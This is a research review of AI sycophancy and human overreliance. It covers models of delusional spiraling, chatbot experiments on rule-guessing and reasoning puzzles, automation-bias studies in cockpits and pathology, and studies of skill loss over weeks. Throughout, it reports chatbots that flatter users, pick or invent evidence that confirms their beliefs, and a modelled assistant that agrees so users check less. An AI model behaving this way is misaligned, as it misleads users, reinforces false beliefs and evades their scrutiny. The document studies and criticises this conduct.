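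Now suppose she is using the agreeable assistant but thinks it is the discerning one. She calculates that a check is worth £6 and gets on the train without checking. Her reasoning is sound, but she has accepted an expected loss of £18 to avoid a cost of £10. Without an assistant she would have checked, because a 40% chance of a £50 fine is an expected loss of £20.

She doesn't need to know exactly how often the assistant endorses false claims. With these costs, she should check whenever the chance of error is above 20%, which happens when the assistant endorses more than about 36% of false claims. If she guessed 50% when the true rate was 80%, she would still correctly decide to check.

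Skipping a check can also be reasonable when the user has judged the assistant correctly. If the clerk caught only half of all invalid tickets, a check would save £9 and wouldn't be worth the queue. The same would be true if the traveller's employer paid half of any fine, although the employer would rather she checked. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes both possibilities in a model of workers who can do a task themselves or give it to an AI and check the result. Its version of the rule also includes the effort of redoing the work and the chance that the worker's own attempt fails.

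In this model, workers who are bad at spotting errors may delegate a lot and check little, because their checks would rarely catch anything. Their employer can be worse off than before the workers had AI. A tiny difference in skill can determine whether a worker does a whole task by hand or delegates all of it. None of this requires bias, so a low rate of checking doesn't prove that users are careless or that an assistant has misled them.

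Users also need a way to estimate how discerning an assistant is. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models people who judge sources by comparing them with their own reasoning. In the model, even small biases in that reasoning can lead different people to trust very different sources and become overconfident in their own judgement. A user who judged assistants this way would overrate an agreeable one.

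### How chosen examples create false confidence

An assistant can side with users without saying they are right, by choosing examples that fit their beliefs. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths work out how this would affect an ideal reasoner. Their derivation covers any number of hypotheses, but two are enough to follow the steps.

Suppose 100 people are each 60% sure that a café is good. If it is good, 80% of its reviews are favourable, and if it is bad, 20% are. In line with their 60% confidence, 60 of the people tell an assistant that the café is good and 40 say it is bad. An unbiased assistant ignores what the person says and passes on one of the café's reviews at random. A sycophantic assistant supplies the kind of review that the café would get if the person were right. With the sycophantic assistant, someone who says "good" has an 80% chance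 of seeing a favourable review and someone who says "bad" has a 20% chance, whether or not the café is good.

With the sycophantic assistant, 56 people see a favourable review, 48 of whom said "good" and 8 of whom said "bad". They think the review was chosen at random, so they become 86% sure the café is good. The other 44 see an unfavourable review and drop to 27%. The average across all 100 people is still 60%.

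The average doesn't change because the reviews arrive in exactly the proportions that people's beliefs predict. Someone who is 60% sure the café is good should expect a favourable review 56% of the time, and 56% of these people get one. The reviews therefore only reflect what people already believed. If the café is bad, an unbiased assistant would have shown a favourable review to about 20 people, and the average would have fallen to 39%.

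Individuals do change their minds, however. If the conversations continue, about 60 people will become nearly certain that the café is good and about 40 nearly certain that it is bad, whether it is actually good or bad. This can happen without any confirmation bias. Their only mistake is to assume that the assistant chose the reviews regardless of what they had said. Someone who knew how it chose them would stay 60% confident that the café is good.

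### Guessing a number rule

Batista and Griffiths tested this idea on 557 people, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, though a natural guess is "numbers that go up by two". A GPT-5.1 chatbot then gave them a new sequence, and they guessed again. Each person made three guesses and saw two sequences from the chatbot.

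| Chatbot | Next sequence for someone who guesses "goes up by two" | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | One that breaks the guess, such as 2, 8, 14 | 14.1% |
| Agreeable in tone | The chatbot's own choice, with enthusiastic praise | 11.8% |
| Confirming | One that fits the guess, such as 8, 10, 12 | 8.4% |
| Default | The chatbot's own choice, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

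People who used the default chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences, a gap of 23.6 percentage points (95% interval 13.2 to 34.0). The comparison between confirming and disconfirming sequences was inconclusive (*p* = 0.143). Compared with disconfirming sequences, confirming ones could have lowered the discovery rate by as much as 14.5 points or raised it by as much as 2.9.

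The differences in confidence were much clearer. Between the first guess and the last, confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 points with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 points with the random one, even though people who saw random sequences solved the puzzle most often. Much of the drop in the random group was justified, since seven in ten of them were still wrong. With the confirming chatbot, more than nine in ten were wrong, and those who were wrong had become 10.5 points more confident.

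In the random group, 16.1% of participants dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, and those who left may have been the most confused. These dropouts probably don't explain the difference in discovery rates. Even if a fifth of the random group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would have been about 24%, still four times the rate with the default chatbot.

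The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than tone. The agreeable chatbot had instructions to make people feel intelligent and correct, yet its users found the rule twice as often as the default chatbot's users. With only about 100 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The random chatbot's users did far better than both groups because of the sequences it showed them.

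Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar pattern when people discussed decisions with a chatbot. The share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's side predicted its effect on the user's choices better than its agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. This is a correlation, but it fits the experiment by Rathje and colleagues, in which sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme only when the chatbots offered facts.

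Contradicting people's guesses also seems to have helped less than ignoring them. One possible reason is that the sequence 2, 8, 14 rules out "goes up by two" but suggests "goes up by six", while random even numbers don't suggest any regular step. A chatbot that contradicts its users still chooses examples based on what they think. In Batista and Griffiths' theory, people approach the truth when the choice of examples doesn't depend on their opinion. Many outside sources meet this condition. For example, a heart charity's page about coughing is the same for every visitor, though users can lose this benefit if they search in a biased way.

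### Can an ideal reasoner fall into a delusion?

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use simulations to test whether a long conversation could make an ideal reasoner nearly certain of something false. They wanted to explain reports of people who had become convinced of outlandish ideas while talking to chatbots. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

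The simulated user starts undecided on a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, choosing each answer with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, such as that day's headlines, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. In an impartial reply, the chatbot reports one of them at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just given, even if it has to make something up.

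Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They called a conversation a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became 99% sure of the false answer.

Each report changes the odds by a factor of 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), so the user becomes 99% confident in the wrong answer after receiving 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones. With an impartial chatbot, this happens by bad luck in less than 1% of conversations. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, it happens in half of them, because the chatbot tends to reinforce whichever answer the user favours first. The rate is significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten is sycophantic.

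False evidence can cause spirals by itself, but sycophancy makes them more common. When the chatbot made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, spirals were less frequent at every level. A sycophantic chatbot supports the user's wrong opinion, which makes the user more likely to state it again in the next round.

Restricting the chatbot to true evidence made spirals less common but did not prevent them. If the user states the false answer, an impartial chatbot gives her misleading evidence 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of its two items of evidence is misleading, which is 64% of the time. With ten items to choose from, it could do so more than 99% of the time, and a real assistant can draw on far more than ten facts about vaccines. A user who looked up each claim would find it was true, so to discover the problem she would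 have to look for evidence the assistant had left out.

### Does it help to know that the assistant is sycophantic?

The user in these simulations assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows how a chatbot chooses its replies when it is sycophantic but not how often it is sycophantic. She estimates that frequency from the conversation while trying to work out the right answer.

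Spirals were much rarer for the informed user. If the chatbot was sycophantic most of the time, she noticed, discounted its replies and stayed nearly undecided. When between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, presumably because enough replies were honest for her to keep listening. A chatbot that could only select true evidence misled her more often than one that could invent evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selection is harder to detect.

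The paper compares this to a result in economics called Bayesian persuasion, in which a prosecutor can raise the rate at which a judge convicts even if the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. But probability theory limits how often a user with correct assumptions can be badly wrong. If she starts out 50% sure of a claim, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. A user who wrongly trusts the chatbot can face a risk of 1 in 2. Most of the danger in the model therefore comes from a false assumption about the chatbot, which even perfect reasoning can't correct if the user never questions it.

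Chandra and colleagues argue that small risks still matter when a system has many users, and quote Sam Altman of OpenAI: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". But probably only a small share of users ever spend 100 rounds discussing one doubtful belief.

Conlon and Schwardmann use a similar model to explain why people's views in their experiment ended up closer together after they talked to a chatbot that favoured their side. In the model, users who expect one-sided advice correct for it by the right amount on average, so only unexpected sycophancy misleads them. Consistent with this, views converged more among people who used AI tools at least weekly than among less frequent users (*p* = 0.02), though frequent users may differ in other ways. Suspicion also doesn't always protect people. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he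 was trapped in a false universe and continued to spiral even after he suspected his chatbot of sycophancy.

### When would a check break the spiral?

The simulated users can't check anything outside the conversation, but the rule about costs suggests when they would want to. With the traveller's costs, a check stops seeming worthwhile at 80% confidence. A user who starts undecided and trusts the chatbot passes that point after four more supporting replies than opposing ones, long before she reaches 99%.

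An early check would also do more good than a late one. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time contradicts her. If she was 60% sure of the false answer, her confidence should fall to about 7%. If she was 99% sure, it should fall only to about 84%, and she could reasonably conclude that the source was probably wrong. She would then be overrelying on the assistant despite having checked, without any error in her reasoning at that point. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), which presents a later mathematical model of such spirals, finds that genuine outside information can dislodge a rigid false belief.

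Real conversations provide some evidence for the feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs in which 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs significantly better than one without the chatbots' influence on users. The logs came from people with delusions, so they don't show how often ordinary conversations develop this way.

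A user could also ask a friend, but this is a poor check if the friend knows only what the user has told them. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) extended the spiralling model by having the user talk to another person afterwards. Informed users almost never became deluded, yet they distorted the other person's beliefs 85% to 95% as much as naive users did. Konigsberg argues that moderate-sounding bias spreads because it doesn't arouse suspicion.

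Part of this effect may just be missing knowledge. Konigsberg measures distortion against a user who talked to an impartial chatbot and would usually have learned the truth and passed it on. An informed user who learned little from a sycophantic chatbot has less truth to share, which counts as distortion even if she spreads no falsehoods.

### Could selective checking make assistants more sycophantic?

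Users' checking habits might also influence how companies train their assistants. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company whose assistant is less reliable on some topics than its advertising suggests. The company wants users to believe the advertising, and gains nothing directly when the assistant agrees with them.

Suppose a user thinks her car is worth £10,000 and the assistant's best estimate is £12,000. A sycophantic answer would be closer to her view, such as £11,000, and an exaggerated answer would be further from it, such as £13,000. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best to exaggerate. A very accurate assistant has good evidence, so its answers tend to differ more from what users expect. A less accurate assistant can imitate it by exaggerating that difference. More frequent checks reduce this exaggeration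 but never eliminate it.

The result changes if users mostly check answers that surprise them. The company may then gain by moving its answers towards a user's own view, because the user is less likely to check them. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's examples, users never check an answer that matches their expectations, and check up to a quarter of the most surprising ones. The assistant then moves its answer towards the user's view in about 85% of cases.

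This doesn't show that any company trains its assistant for this reason. The model assumes that the company sets a policy in advance, that users know the policy, and that a check reveals the exact truth. The evidence that sycophancy comes from training on users' ratings is more direct. But if Cheng and Reshidi are right, removing the reward for agreement would not remove every incentive to agree.

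Their model also shows that checking surprising answers more often isn't always rational. In the model, a surprising answer is more likely to come from an accurate assistant, so a user who only wants a good estimate should check it less. Checking it more makes sense if the stakes rise quickly enough as answers become more surprising. For example, the car owner might sell only if the assistant's figure were much higher than hers, in which case a mistake in an unsurprising answer would cost her nothing. By contrast, the man who believes that coughing stops a heart attack will act on his belief unless something stops him, so a mistaken answer is most dangerous when it agrees with him.

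## What does research on other automated advice show?

Pilots, plant operators and doctors worked with automated advice for decades before chatbots existed. The older systems did not flatter their users and had no information about what they believed, yet people often failed to check the advice. Research on these systems shows how much checking can decline even when a system isn't agreeable. A few medical studies also show what happens when a machine makes the same mistake as its user.

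### Watching a machine that seems reliable

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system missed some, which participants had to catch themselves. For some participants, the system caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either low or high. For others, it alternated between the low and high shares every ten minutes.

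After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at catching the system's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. This was true even though some of the constant systems performed badly throughout, so people may stop watching a machine because it is predictable, even if it isn't very good.

When people only had to monitor the system, they caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Complacency seems to have depended on other tasks competing for their attention. Users of AI assistants often have other tasks too, as when they ask a question in the middle of writing a report or fixing a program. But having only one task may not be enough to protect people. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites evidence that automation bias occurs even then, perhaps because the machine's output is hard to verify.

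### Missed events and wrong prompts

A missed failure is easier to interpret if we know how often people miss the same event without a machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made this comparison in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button when their plane passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

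The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The gauges and map showed every event, so the miss rate comes close to measuring independent checking. Students with the aid either looked at the gauges and map less or took in less when they looked.

The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which students could have caught by looking at the gauges or the map. On average they followed 3.92 of the six (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six. It is less clear that a lack of checking caused these errors. Skitka recognised that students might not have looked at the gauge, or might have looked and believed the aid instead, but this experiment scored only how they responded, not where they looked. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about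 such errors, because the errors have several causes and more training will not fix all of them.

The students did not have an especially high opinion of the aid. They estimated on average that it announced 81% of events, when it really announced 94%. Someone who expects a machine to miss nearly one event in five has a good reason to keep watching the gauges. Students who thought the aid failed more often did make fewer errors. (The report's text describes this relationship the other way round, apparently because it treats estimates of failure as estimates of reliability.)

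Two beliefs were more strongly correlated with following wrong instructions (0.59 and 0.66): that the aid made students' responses more accurate, and that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map. Students reported these beliefs afterwards, so some may have been explaining their own behaviour. Still, the results suggest that people can doubt a machine and leave the checking to it anyway, which researchers would miss if they asked only about trust.

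Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, because its correct prompts prevented more errors than the aid caused.

In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Having a second person did not detectably reduce either kind of error, even though the researchers told both members of each pair to monitor the instruments. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to do, so they may have had little attention left for the instruments. Still, the result suggests that asking a colleague to check an AI's answer adds little if the colleague reads only that answer.

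### Why experts make these mistakes too

In their 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They found both problems in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and training did not prevent automation bias.

If the cause is inattention, it makes sense that expertise doesn't solve the problem, because skill at reading a gauge doesn't help a pilot who isn't looking at it. After hundreds of uneventful flights with a system, she has good evidence that it works and will sensibly pay more attention to other things.

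Expertise can help more when people examine the advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which a language model explained its diagnoses. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for bad advice. However, study participants know their task is to judge the cases, while a doctor on a busy ward may not stop to weigh each recommendation.

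### When an AI shares a doctor's mistake

In the cockpit experiments, the machine's mistakes were unrelated to what the operator already believed. In medicine, a doctor often forms an opinion before seeing the AI's, so incorrect AI advice can reinforce the doctor's own error, which Rosenbacke (2025) calls "false confirmation". An agreeable assistant has a similar effect when it endorses a user's false belief.

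*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with help from an AI. Almost none of them changed a wrong diagnosis when the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study. Most of those doctors would presumably have kept the same diagnosis without the AI, so to show that agreement does harm, researchers need evidence that it changes how people treat their own mistakes.

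Rosbach and colleagues looked for such evidence among 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. This is the pathology experiment that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cited. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again, this time with an estimate from a real image-recognition AI that made real mistakes.

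The closer the AI's estimate was to an expert's first one, the closer the expert's final answer was to the AI's. This would happen even if agreement had no special effect. For example, an expert who always averaged her first estimate with the AI's would move from 40% to 45% if the AI said 50%, ending 5 points from the AI's figure. If the AI said 80%, she would move from 40% to 60%, ending 20 points away. She would appear to favour the AI when its estimate was closer to hers, although she gave its advice the same weight both times.

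The researchers therefore estimated the weights directly, using cases where both the first and final answers were wrong by more than five percentage points. They compared cases where the AI shared the expert's error with cases where its estimate was further from the expert's.

| AI's estimate | Cases | Weight on expert's first estimate | Weight on AI's estimate | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
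| Within 15 points, and wrong in the same direction | 78 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
| More than 15 points away | 139 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

Experts appear to have given the AI more weight when it shared their error, and they were more confident in the result. The weights are uncertain, though, because when two estimates are close together, it's hard to tell which one a final answer follows. Case selection also differed between the rows, because only the first required the expert and the AI to err in the same direction. And after two weeks, experts may have forgotten their first estimate, so the AI may have been agreeing with a new impression of the case.

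Some of the extra confidence may have been justified. The AI did not use the expert's first answer, so a match between the two was evidence that the answer was correct.

Half of the images had a ten-second timer. With the timer, experts relied more on the AI overall, but whether it agreed with them made less difference. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that under pressure people follow the AI whatever it recommends, so automation bias replaces confirmation bias. A companion paper, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), reported an automation bias rate of 7%, meaning cases where wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate. The AI still improved the experts' overall performance.

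Neither paper measured whether the experts looked at an image again or counted cells more carefully.

### When agreement decides whether anyone checks

A hospital could also decide to skip a second human opinion when an AI agrees with the first doctor. *AI and XAI second opinion* describes a debate between medical ethicists about this. Kempt and Nagel would let an AI provide the second opinion unless its conclusion differs significantly from the first doctor's. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees. The paper argues that the right policy depends on how often an AI confirms a doctor's wrong conclusion, and that these errors seem very hard to detect.

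Suppose a doctor makes 100 yes-or-no diagnoses and gets 20 wrong. An AI is right 90% of the time, whatever the doctor thinks. It will disagree with 18 of the 20 mistakes, so if the hospital calls in a second doctor after every disagreement, nearly all the mistakes will be reviewed. Now suppose the AI repeats the doctor's answer in half of all cases. It will disagree with only nine of the mistakes, and the other 11 will go unreviewed because the AI appears to confirm them.

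This level of copying is plausible, given how often the AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues repeated the diagnoses it had been given. The ethicists' proposal could work if the AI is never given the first opinion, but would work much less well if it is.

### Do people surrender their judgement to chatbots?

Researchers have recently studied this older question in experiments with chatbots. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They consider it broader than automation bias because the person stops reasoning altogether, rather than making a specific error with a specific tool.

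In one study, people received seven puzzles from a test in which an answer that comes to mind quickly is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

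The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who "followed" its wrong answer might have given the same answer anyway. A better measure is the change in accuracy, from 45.8% without the chatbot to 31.5% when its answers were wrong. This 14.3-point drop is averaged over all puzzles, including those for which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot made no difference to those, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it, which is still a large effect.

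The chatbot's mistakes were the tempting ones, so it must sometimes have confirmed what a person was already thinking. In those cases the experiment resembled the medical studies of false confirmation. But Shaw and Nave did not ask people for their own answer before they opened the chat, so we can't tell from the results how often the chatbot confirmed a mistake and how often it led someone to abandon a correct answer.

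People with access to the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers.

In a second experiment, a 30-second time limit made people less accurate, but they did not follow more of the chatbot's wrong answers (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a limit).

### Rewards and feedback

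The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether bonuses and immediate feedback would make people more careful. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether their answer was correct. The control group received no bonus or feedback. Everyone solved one puzzle without the chatbot as a baseline.

| Experiment and group | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
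|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, control | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People who opened the chat rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers when they received rewards and feedback, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they were better at telling the two apart. Shaw and Nave conclude that rewards and feedback reduce cognitive surrender but don't eliminate it.

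However, the rewarded group also did much better without the chatbot. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 11.7 points in the control group and 18.7 points in the rewarded group, compared with working without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the money and feedback reduced the harm. People may have tried harder on every puzzle without becoming more wary of the chatbot. The experiment also can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more, because the same people received both.

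People's confidence was again a poor guide to the chatbot's mistakes. They rated their confidence after each answer, before any feedback, and were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong (*p* = 0.68).

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, the odds were about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in trust. Similarly, in the survey by Lee and colleagues, more confidence in AI was associated with less critical thinking. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have affected people's trust in it. Yazan and colleagues also measured trust afterward in their browser-tracking experiment.

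None of the three experiments measured checking directly. The researchers told online participants not to use outside help, so the main way to check was to work through the puzzle. Shaw and Nave inferred a lack of scrutiny mostly from people's answers. Some people may have thought carefully about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, which would be overreliance but not surrender.

### How far does the comparison go?

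Skitka's students seem to have treated an automated aid's silence as a sign that nothing needed their attention. The man who says in passing that coughing stops a heart attack may treat an assistant's lack of correction the same way, even if the assistant never says he is right.

Older automated aids failed at times unrelated to what their users believed. The aid in Skitka's study missed events at arbitrary moments, so a student who glanced at the gauges now and then had a reasonable chance of noticing what it missed. A sycophantic assistant fails most often when its user is already mistaken, which is also when the user is least likely to look for a problem, so it could do more harm at the same error rate.

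People also have fewer chances to learn that an agreeable assistant is unreliable. The students could see the gauges contradict the aid, and they ended up underrating it. Users whose assistant repeats their beliefs see no contradiction until they consult another source or something goes wrong. The cockpit research suggests that people monitor a machine less when they can leave the work to it, but provides no evidence that agreement makes a machine seem more competent.

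Researchers could test whether agreement reduces monitoring by adapting the flight simulator. Students would first enter their own reading of a gauge that is hard to see, and then an aid would report its reading. For half of the students, the aid's errors would be random. For the other half, the aid would make just as many errors, but most would repeat the student's own mistakes. All students could press a button to see the exact value, but doing so would take them away from the joystick for a few seconds. If the second group pressed the button less often, agreement would have reduced checking even though both aids were equally reliable.

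## Does the effect grow over weeks of use?

Most experiments on agreeable assistants last less than an hour, but people use assistants for months. Two longer studies come closest to showing what happens over time. In one, people discussed news stories with a chatbot over four weeks. In the other, people got personal advice for three weeks from a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. Neither study measured whether people checked information for themselves, and neither clearly shows that agreement does more harm the longer it continues.

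### Three changes that look alike

Suppose the man with the coughing theory used to look up medical claims, but after six months with an assistant he no longer does. He may have lost some of his skill at finding and recognising good sources. He may still have the skill but less motivation, so he gives up sooner. Or he may have learned to trust the assistant because it was right nearly every time he checked.

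| What changed | Can he still check well? | Does he try when he has no assistant? | Does he check more if the assistant starts making obvious mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | No | Yes, with poor results | Yes, with poor results |
| Lost motivation | Yes | Less than before | Not much |
| Learned trust | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers often take the assistant away and see how people perform without it. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that a drop in performance without the assistant does not by itself show lost competence. An accountant is slower without a spreadsheet, whether or not spreadsheets have weakened her arithmetic. They add that before-and-after comparisons need a second group with a different history, because people also change with practice and time.

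### Four weeks of judging the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues at MIT described the news study in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), which they presented in 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They recruited 105 British and American adults and analysed data from the 67 who finished all three sessions and passed the attention checks. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, each person judged whether four headlines with images were real or fake, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot, and judged them again. Participants then judged four new items alone.

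The chatbot searched the web, argued with people who were wrong, and reinforced the judgement of people who were right. The researchers had removed the items it misclassified in testing, so its guidance should nearly always have been correct. The study did not vary agreeableness, because everyone used the same chatbot, which was not designed to be sycophantic.

People were 21.3 percentage points more accurate after discussing an item with the chatbot than before. But when they judged new items alone straight afterwards, they scored 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. People took both of these tests just after using the chatbot, although Conner-Simons, in the MIT article *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, describes the result as a fall "compared to before the study started".

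The tests people took before each conversation are a better guide to lasting skill, because two weeks had passed since they last used the chatbot. On these, accuracy fell by 6.8 points between weeks 0 and 4, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains part of the steeper fall, and that people partly recovered between sessions. But the steeper fall averaged 7.7 points per two weeks and the other 3.5, each with a standard error of 2.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* is about 0.18 if the two estimates are independent).

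The steeper fall came almost entirely from fake items, where accuracy dropped by about 13 points every two weeks. There is no sign that people judged more of the real items correctly, as they should have if they had just become more willing to believe everything.

The study had no comparison group that did the same task without AI, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. People may have been bored by their third 40-minute session, or the later items may have been harder. The study therefore can't separate lost skill from lost motivation, or show that the chatbot caused either.

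The study also measured how well people spot fakes by looking at them, rather than whether they check them. One participant said in week 4 that the AI had taught them to compare many credible sources. In the tests, participants gave only a verdict and a confidence rating, so the results did not show whether anyone had picked up that habit.

### Who became passive, and did questions help?

Rani and colleagues also sorted the 67 participants by how they described their thinking in weeks 0 and 4. The researchers called 14 (21%) "Dependency Developers", people who moved from relying on their own judgement to accepting the AI's. One wrote that the chatbot had compared the sources "for me, so I was fairly passive in this process". Eight others grew more sceptical of the AI, and 15 relied on themselves throughout. These groups are rough, since the paper quotes the same participant to illustrate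 both the passive group and the sceptical one.

People's agreement with the chatbot, measured by counting phrases such as "makes sense", rose from 20.9% in week 0 to 28.5% in week 4. The chatbot was nearly always right, so agreement may have risen because people learned to trust it. They did not question it any less in week 4 than at the start.

People tended to be better at spotting new fakes on their own later if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, such as "What details can you verify?" (*r* = 0.29, *p* = 0.047). During the conversation, such questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy. Danry, one of the lead authors, told MIT that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at teaching people to judge for themselves.

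This idea is promising, but the evidence is thin. The researchers examined up to 21 habits, so about one could reach *p* < 0.05 by chance. The chatbot asked guiding questions in 40 of the 48 cases they analysed, which leaves only eight for comparison. Guiding questions also correlated more strongly with accuracy before the conversations (*r* = 0.46). Rani and colleagues suggest that people had learned from earlier sessions, but the chatbot may also have asked more questions of people who were already good judges, since it argued only with people who were wrong.

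### Do people lose skill or stop trying?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) included the comparison group that the news study lacked. Its three experiments lasted only about 15 minutes each, but the researchers also recorded whether people gave up. Some of the 1,222 participants practised fractions or reading comprehension with GPT-5, which had the fraction answers in advance, and others practised alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems, which they could skip without penalty.

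| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved after practising alone | Skipped after using AI | Skipped after practising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The difference in skipping was not significant in the second experiment (*p* = 0.24). The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weaker people with AI could reach three by copying. The researchers fixed this in the second experiment by testing people beforehand.

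Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation, separate from ability, though people are more likely to skip a problem they can't do. Skipping doesn't explain the whole difference. Of the problems they attempted, people in the first experiment solved about 71% after using AI and 83% after practising alone. In the second, the figures were about 79% and 83%. The AI users may have missed practice rather than lost a skill, because the others had just worked through 11 or 12 problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake.

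How people used the AI seems to matter too. In the second experiment, people who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison has the same weakness as the finding about guiding questions.

Some evidence suggests that people lose skill over longer periods of AI use. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite an observational study in which doctors found fewer growths during unaided colonoscopies after routinely working with AI. They also re-examine an experiment in which students who practised maths with unrestricted AI did worse on a later exam without it, and find that this result depends on the statistical method. Neither study varied how agreeable the AI was.

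### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

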